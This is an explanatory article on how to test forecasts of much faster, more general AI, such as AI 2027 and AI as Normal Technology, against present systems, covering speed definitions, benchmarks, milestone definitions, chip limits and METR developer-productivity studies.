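# Testing forecasts of much faster and more general AI against what systems can do now

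## What the forecasts say and what counts as present capability

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most of the disagreement is about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies first train these models to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions, write software and operate other programs. Some forecasters expect that within a few years such systems will think tens of times faster than people and do nearly any intellectual task as well as an expert. Others expect useful but gradual change over decades. Both groups cite the same tests of the same systems, so to check a forecast, readers need to know exactly what it predicts and what people mean when they report that an AI system "can" do something today.

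### What "faster" can mean

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary. Following the book, *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom distinguished this from a collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he pointed out that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. This is an argument about how far machines could surpass the human brain. It gives no date, and no test of a 2026 system could contradict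 it.

Thinking speed and number of copies are easy to confuse because both increase the work done per day. The same reading-group summary gives the example of searching the internet for a fact. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one. Copies help when a job can be split into parts, but they have to spend time communicating. They help little with a long proof in which each step depends on the last, where faster thinking helps a good deal.

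Research speed, meaning how quickly a whole field advances, is a separate measure. One reader, commenting under that summary, claimed from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries. An unpublished count in a comment thread is weak evidence, but whether or not this explains the decline, a thousand times more researchers would not make a thousand times more discoveries, and there is no obvious reason why artificial researchers would be different.

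The most careful definition of research speed comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their "AI R&D progress multiplier" is 1.5 if a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The measure includes the time experiments take. It counts better algorithms but not growth in computing power, which they estimate accounts for about half of all AI progress. So if algorithms advance ten times as fast while computing power grows at its usual pace, AI as a whole advances only about 5.5 times as fast (half of ten plus half of one).

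A high multiplier also can't last indefinitely. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability has been halving every year. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but they estimate that it would halve perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and physical limits stopped the decline.

None of this shows how general a system is, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does at expert level. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can't do anything else. *AI 2027* describes a fictional model of early 2026 that knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has not played before. A forecast of very fast AI could therefore be right about programming but wrong about most other work.

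### The forecasts of rapid change

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a "powerful AI" that absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Its owner could run millions of copies on the hardware used to train it. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, and have every tool that a person working remotely has. This definition combines thinking speed, number of copies and generality, so an existing system might meet one part of it and fall far short of the others.

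The figure of 10 to 100 is more an assumption of the essay than a prediction. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, then set timing aside and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived. He repeated the definition, including the figure, in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

He did not expect science to speed up a hundredfold, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, particle physicists lack data that cleverness can't replace, and clinical trials have to follow the law. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and he guessed that more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries "by 10x or more". Tenfold is also the low end of the essay's range for thinking speed.

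*AI 2027*, which came out on 3 April 2025, is far more specific. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses each AI model to help build the next. The main figures are these:

| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies and thinking speed | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | no figure | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | no figure | 3 times |
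| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 copies, no speed given | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | about 50 times |

The March row shows how much the columns can differ. Kokotajlo and colleagues count the 200,000 copies as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That is the labour of 1.5 million top coders, but it only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because research takes more than coding and additional coding brings diminishing returns. From March to September the thinking speed rises by two thirds and the number of copies by half, yet research speed rises more than twelvefold. Speed and numbers don't grow nearly enough to explain that, so much of it has to come from better work. Agent-3 is weak at research taste, the judgement of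 which experiments are worth running, whereas a single copy of Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any human. The last row gives 50 for both thinking speed and research speed, but clocking a real model at 50 times human speed would confirm only the first and reveal very little about the second.

In the scenario, generality also increases in steps. A "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" follows in August and does the same for all the intellectual tasks of AI research. A system that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task doesn't arrive until December.

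The forecasters were less sure of 2027 than the title suggests. They chose it because it was the single most likely year, but their median dates, the years by which they gave even odds, were later. Their forecast up to the end of 2026 rests mostly on extending existing trends. After that, they thought it plausible that events could run up to about five times slower or faster. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the five authors, said that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people a hypothesis to work with. He added that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

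### The forecast of slower change, and what both sides expect by 2029

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and see many "speed limits" between a new capability and its effect on the economy: somebody has to build products, companies have to reorganise their work, and regulators have to be satisfied. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the debate, describes the process as a decades-long chain from inventions through products and adoption to changes in laws and organisations, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the decisive progress happens inside one company's research lab.

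This matters for testing because much of the slower forecast concerns adoption, and a model's test score can rise quickly without contradicting that part. But Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a lab could produce a fully general system merely by enlarging its language models. They think such a system would need extended interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. The forecasters reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start to improve itself at some point in the next two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find.

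For the next few years, though, the two groups expect surprisingly similar things. In November 2025, members of both set out their shared expectations in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues). They use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that perform as well as top humans at virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that before that point AI is a normal technology, and that when it automates one part of a job, something else becomes the bottleneck. They think AI systems may match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the capability tests that companies cited for the leading models of 2025. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They all expect that strong AGI will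 probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI will not be discovering new science independently in early 2029.

The forecasters agree with this last part "only barely". By then, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. When *AI 2027* came out, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

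Both camps predicted that AI would score high on tests and also fail at tasks such as booking a flight, so neither result favors one camp over the other. The narrower evidence that could distinguish between them concerns whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether success on tests carries over to work that nobody designed as a test.

### What people measure when they measure AI

Most figures for AI performance come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for instance, a system tries to fix reported faults in real software and scores when its repair passes the project's own tests. In the joint essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a system could beat people at SWE-bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The forecasters accept that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real work but think it is smaller. They treat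 a few benchmarks built around AI research and long software tasks as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

Any one benchmark covers little and eventually becomes too easy, so some organisations combine many into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version. The statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. An index is good for following the trend, but it doesn't show which jobs a model can do. For that, researchers increasingly use a time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

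A bare model only turns text or other input into output. To act on its own, it needs a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that lets Anthropic's models work as programmers. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that the harness included specialised roles and an agent to detect cheating. It is hard to tell from the announcement how much of the achievement is due to the model.

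For this reason, the fair comparison for a forecast is usually the deployed system, which is the model together with the tools, software and human support that people use with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same thesis, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether the product is useful. A model may also do better with good tools and software around it than it did in a plain test.

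A model can be deployed without being on sale, because companies use new models internally before they release them and never release some of them in the same form. In the forecasters' scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, has its superhuman coder at work by March 2027, and sells the public only a smaller, weaker version in July. If that happened, someone testing public models in June would wrongly conclude that the forecast had failed. But outsiders cannot examine an internal model. Google did not publish the prompt, code or logs from its operating-system project, so nobody outside the company could check what the agents had done. A claim about an unreleased system should count as evidence, but it should be given less weight the less the company lets others see.

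In late 2026 the strongest systems are language models in elaborate harnesses, and they can work for hours on software and some kinds of research with little or no help. Even Kapoor and Narayanan took Google's project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The best scores are at or near the maximum on several benchmarks that were difficult a year or two ago. People still set the research agenda at the companies that build these systems. No company has publicly demonstrated anything like the scenario's 200,000 copies doing the work of top coders at 30 times human speed, but those copies do not appear in the scenario until March 2027.

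## Stating a forecast so that evidence can contradict it

A forecast is worth testing only if some possible result would show that it was wrong, and people have to agree on that result before they see it. This requires the forecast to specify five things, and few public forecasts of AI specify them all: which system has to do what, which people it has to match, how well and by when it has to do so, who judges the outcome and from what data, and under what conditions the forecast applies.

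Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" comes closer than most to being a forecast that evidence can contradict. In March 2025, in a post about its recommendations to the US government, the company wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Later that year, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction so that people could check it. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the prediction's chance of coming true at around 6%.

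### Turning a prediction into a test

Anthropic used Amodei's definition, but nobody can directly check whether a system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", so Greenblatt named the work such a system should be able to do. It should be able to do AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would. In most scientific fields, it should be able to take over nearly all the remote research work at any one company. It should also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He didn't require it to do all this at once, since there might not be enough computing power, and he accepted that its developer might not release it.

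The choice of human comparison can easily shift the forecast date. A system that beats a competent professional may still lose to the best one, and Greenblatt thinks AI often takes more than a year to close that gap. He measures a task's length by how long it takes an engineer with the right skills but no special knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner, so by their time the same task would count as shorter and the AI's success as less impressive.

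Greenblatt read "early 2027" in Anthropic's prediction as the first third of the year, but to be generous he allowed the whole first half and set the test for the start of July. If AI obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work by then, the prediction has failed. A system that automated AI research but not most office work would not clearly confirm or refute the prediction. In that case, Greenblatt treats automating AI research as the minimum that Anthropic predicted, and he thinks people inside AI companies could fairly easily judge whether it had happened.

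Readers also need a probability, and Anthropic's wording implied several. The post said "we expect", but the document the company submitted said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt settled on about 50%, so a miss would count against the company's view but would not refute it. According to Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could emerge within one to two years, a forecast that can't be tested until January 2028.

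In November 2026 a dispute over one of Anthropic's own thresholds showed why a forecast should also name a judge. The company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, then gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, 11 weeks inside the company to check. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. In a comment quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI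 #193*. With a range that wide, the answer depends on who is judging and whether they use the best estimate or the low end. Outsiders can't determine who is right, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report.

A forecaster also has to choose in advance which data will test the forecast, because different sources can give different results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. If he is right, a benchmark could confirm a forecast that "AI will finish week-long tasks" while the companies' own records contradict it.

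Finally, a forecaster should state the conditions the forecast depends on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The assumption is reasonable, but unless they define "substantial", they could blame any miss on a slowdown. The question could well arise, since Amodei has called on the whole industry to slow down. A more precise condition would specify how long a pause counts and name the companies, for example "no pause of more than three months in training at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google".

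### Results to expect before the deadline

A test in July 2027 comes too late for anyone who needs to prepare for powerful AI in March. Greenblatt therefore worked out what people should see along the way if Anthropic was right. He borrowed the order of events from *AI 2027*, where a system about as capable as powerful AI arrives in September 2027. In his judgement, real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had it in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months from that point and Anthropic's prediction left 17, so he cut the intervals to about 60% of their length and then adjusted some of them by hand. This gave the following timeline:

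| Date | What people should see if Anthropic is right |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
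| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

He uses "5 times" to mean that the help is worth as much to the company as having every research engineer do the whole job, meetings included, five times as fast. This is hard to measure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, on average. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people can misjudge their own productivity, so it doesn't establish that the September milestone has been met. Over the preceding year, Anthropic's capability index rose only 1.9 times as fast as before, but the index tracks how good the models are and not how much they help engineers,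 so it doesn't settle the question either.

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower than in this timeline. For December 2026 he predicted roughly what the table shows for March, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI typically managing tasks of nearly a day. He expected this mainly because the trend in METR's time horizon pointed to 16-hour tasks at 50% success, and only 3-hour tasks at 80%, by the end of 2026. He also doubted that partial automation would speed up progress enough to match the timeline, since making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that the trend might be too short to rely on, because AI had barely been able to do this kind of software work 18 months earlier.

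He also wrote down in advance how the evidence would change his mind. If the June 2026 milestones were met, he would raise his estimate from 6% to perhaps 15%. If events instead followed his own forecast, he thought Anthropic should admit its prediction was wrong.

Greenblatt had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results are easy to check and the work takes few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the spring of 2026, he raised that estimate to about 20 times and called his error "pretty clear". He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He gave no new figure for powerful AI by early 2027, so the 6% dates from late 2025, and he would probably raise it now.

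### How far the date moves with the definition

People use "AGI" for several quite different systems, so the AI Futures Project forecasts more specific milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say the Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

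Applying the definitions of the coder and the researcher requires comparing an imagined team with no people to a team with no AI. Real companies use both people and AI, so they will never have to choose between those teams, and whether a system meets the definitions will depend largely on insiders' judgement.

The time between these milestones depends on how much AI helps with the research. A commenter on the AI newsletter Interconnects read *AI 2027* as saying that people without AI would need perhaps five years to get from superhuman coders to superhuman AI researchers. In the scenario, AI does much of the work and this step takes five months. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, but they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

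Comparing one person's dates for two milestones shows how much the definition matters. In the spring of 2026 Greenblatt forecast "parity" in AI research, the point at which a company would be better off dismissing everyone who does AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median was early 2031. When he applied the same test to all the work involved in maintaining the AI industry and winning wars, including mining, manufacturing and strategy, his median was late 2034. Cotra's medians for two similar milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032. Widening the range of work added more than two years to each forecaster's median, while their medians for AI research were only about a year apart.

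The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two milestones can be longer than the wait they expect between them. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these long delays add up, which moves the later median further out. He also expects a shorter wait if parity comes early.

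Other forecasters define AGI by a list of tests or by a judge. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would fail. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, without specifying what standard he should use.

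A definition based on jobs needs just as much care. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. A related forecast was that AI would actually be doing half of such jobs within about ten years of AGI. Someone who wanted to bet on that forecast first asked what "knowledge work" meant and whether new jobs would count. AI could meet this definition of AGI years before it took over half the jobs, because employers have to adopt it first.

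### Rewriting "AI will think 100 times faster than us"

This sentence names no system, task, person or date, and it mixes up several kinds of speed. A forecaster who meant it seriously could replace it with three claims:

1. By the end of 2027, one copy of a named model will read and write at least 100 times as fast as a skilled person, as timed by an outside tester.
2. By the same date, the deployed system will take 24 minutes or less to finish jobs that take an expert a 40-hour week, and experts who don't know who did the work will rate it at least as highly.
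3. By the same date, a company using the system will make a year's worth of algorithmic progress in less than four days, without any extra computing power.

Any of these claims could be false while the others were true. A model might write extremely quickly but make so many mistakes, or wait so long for other software, that the job still took all day. Many copies of a slower model could make the second claim true by sharing the work, and slow experiments could make the third false even if the first two were true.

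Greenblatt's timeline contains a good example of a claim about finished work. In that timeline, by late 2026 AI can usually rewrite the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in another language, about 30 times faster than a small human team and with similar performance. A compiler translates code into instructions that a computer can run, so testers can check both the new compiler's output and its speed.

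### Common faults

The easiest way to save a failed forecast is to move the threshold afterwards. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't say whose code, so when the date came a defender could count only Anthropic's code, while a critic could count everyone's. Greenblatt believes the prediction didn't come true, though he calls the situation somewhat complicated. He also thinks the share of code is a poor measure. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, yet they said they were only 20% to 40% faster.

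Changing a threshold can be legitimate if the forecaster discloses the change. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He kept the milestone the same and changed only his estimate of what it requires. But a system with the same measured time horizon now counts as closer to the milestone, and anyone comparing his old and new forecasts should allow for that.

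Another mistake is to read a scenario's most likely year as its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance, 2029 a 15% chance and all later years 40%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. *AI 2027* used the most likely year, and one of its co-authors suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". When the forecasters later published longer timelines, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as the failure of a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project published a clarification in January 2026. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the project objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely years with its new medians.

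The medians moved in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of one in 2027 at a little under 50%. He notes in *AI #194* that even if a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events will come later than the median half the time. A fairly ordinary 2027 would therefore be evidence against these forecasts, but it would not prove that they were foolish.

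Vague wording makes it easy to grade a forecast generously. "Agent" can mean a chatbot that looks up train times or a system that does a month of bookkeeping alone, so a forecast of "useful agents by 2026" is almost impossible to prove wrong. Greenblatt notes that even Amodei's more careful phrase, "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks", could refer to how long a person would need or to how long the AI keeps working. A slow AI might spend a week on something that a person could do in a day. Whether a forecast is "on track" can also depend on what is measured. The AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but according to a passage quoted on Second Thoughts, the project also estimated that uplift was only 17% of what it had predicted by then.

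Sceptics should meet the same standard. Marcus wrote that the future would very probably not unfold as *AI 2027* describes, but that is true of almost any detailed story, and he gave no date by which he could be shown wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the scenario "way off", and its writer looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027. An *AI 2027* author replied that they, too, expected things to take longer than 2027, and asked the critic to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of a superhuman coder.

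## Testing claims about speed: from words per second to finished work

The claim that "AI is 30 times as fast as a person" can refer to how quickly a model writes, how soon it finishes a task, how much more a worker produces with its help, or how many more finished products result. The factor usually shrinks with each successive measure, because people have to check the output and repeat failed attempts, experiments take time to run, and colleagues have to review the work. Most of the good evidence comes from software, because developers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do.

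### Tokens per second

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 6 tokens a second, according to *Why we need more compute for inference*. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, uses 10 words a second as the speed of human thought, more than twice that reading speed. A model that produces 230 tokens a second is therefore about 17 times as fast as human thought by Dean's estimate, but about 40 times as fast as the reader.

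Dean projects these rates for the leading company's AI researchers in 2027. The multiples of human speed are calculated at three quarters of a word per token.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, per copy | Multiple of human thinking speed | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 22 | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 27 | 50 |
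| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 2,000 |

As in the main scenario, research speeds up far more than the AI itself, so the token rate is the least controversial part of the forecast. Dean assumed about 100 tokens a second for OpenAI's models in 2024, and the projection for early 2027 is only 2.3 times that.

Testers have to decide which projection to use. The main scenario gives 30 times human speed for March 2027, which works out to 400 tokens a second, compared with 230 in the supplement. This may be partly because the scenario has only 200,000 copies then, and a company can run each copy faster if it runs fewer of them.

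Chips limit the rate mainly by how fast they can read their memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Dean lists Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, as having 90 gigabytes of memory and reading it at 3.6 terabytes a second. Its successor, the B200, has 192 gigabytes and reads at 8 terabytes a second. Either chip can read its whole memory about 40 times a second, so a model that fills the memory can produce about 40 tokens a second for each user. Companies get higher rates by spreading a model over more chips.

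The Cerebras WSE-3, a specialised chip made from a whole silicon wafer, can read 21,000 terabytes a second from its memory, which holds only 44 gigabytes. For a model small enough to fit, that memory is fast enough for 230 or even 430 tokens a second. But Dean expects the leading model of early 2027 to need 5 terabytes for its weights alone. Storing them would take 114 of these chips, at $2 million to $3 million each.

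Running each copy faster also reduces total output. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the inference chips he expects in 2027 could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the total would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Testers should therefore record the number of copies along with their speed, because a company that demonstrates one very fast copy has not shown that it could run 300,000 at that speed.

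Models often reason at length before they answer, so many of the tokens they generate never reach the user. If a model produces 230 tokens a second and generates eight reasoning tokens for each token of its answer, the user gets about 19 words a second. That is still far faster than anyone can type, but the answer may be wrong.

### Time to finish one task

Suppose a programmer needs an hour to repair a fault by hand. An AI agent writes a repair in two minutes, 30 times as fast, but the programmer needs 15 minutes to check it. If half the attempts fail, a good repair takes two rounds on average, or 34 minutes, which is only about 1.8 times as fast as working by hand. Even if the agent wrote instantly, the checking would take 30 minutes.

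Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers on real tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The tools have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence about current systems. The developers' estimates are still informative because, on average, they overestimated AI's time savings by 40 percentage points.

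METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, but the interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost, because METR considers the data unreliable.

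The design stopped working because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. Timing had also become difficult, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

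The missing tasks and developers are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. It used values deliberately chosen to lean high, to test how much the selection might have lowered the estimates. The trial can't rule out a much larger speed-up among the keenest users, but it doesn't provide evidence of one.

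### When only part of the work gets faster

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how a large speed-up in one part of a job becomes a small one overall. Let *f* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and let *s* be the factor by which it does so. The faster part now takes *f*/*s* of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so the total speed-up is:

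1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A programmer might spend 60% of the week writing code and 40% on reviews, meetings and waiting. If AI makes the coding 30 times as fast, the same work takes 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.42 of the original time, an overall speed-up of about 2.4 times. Even if coding took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.5 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*f*) | That share goes 3 times as fast | 30 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
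|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 12.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 23.3 | 100 |

Making 90% of a job three times as fast helps as much as making 60% of it instant. If AI makes parts of a job 30 times as fast (*s* = 30), those parts must make up about 93% of the job for the whole job to go ten times as fast.

The remaining work often includes experiments. If a test needs two days on a fixed set of machines, a faster researcher still waits two days. Dean expects even the leading AI company to be short of computing power for experiments in 2027. In his forecast, it uses only about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, because a larger share would give it plenty of research labour but leave too little computing power to test their ideas.

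The formula assumes that the job stays the same and that people spend the time they save on the rest of it. In practice, AI adds some work, such as checking, and people choose different tasks once some of them take less time. Researchers therefore have to measure output directly.

### Output per worker

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the product.

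Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and with the output that month of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. But productive developers also generate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods ranged from about 14% to 42%.

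The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The company set no limit on AI use, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

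A count of pull requests reflects faster coding but not how reviewers struggled to keep up with it. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval and merging.

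Surveys are cheaper and can ask about the value of the work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ a great deal. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week. That counts as a large time saving, but without AI the researcher might never have built the display, and the project might have been no worse.

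These answers need separate checking because respondents have to imagine how a month of work would have gone without AI, and the first METR trial showed that people can misjudge this badly. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at about the time METR was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different, and value isn't the same as time, but the contrast is a reason for caution. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

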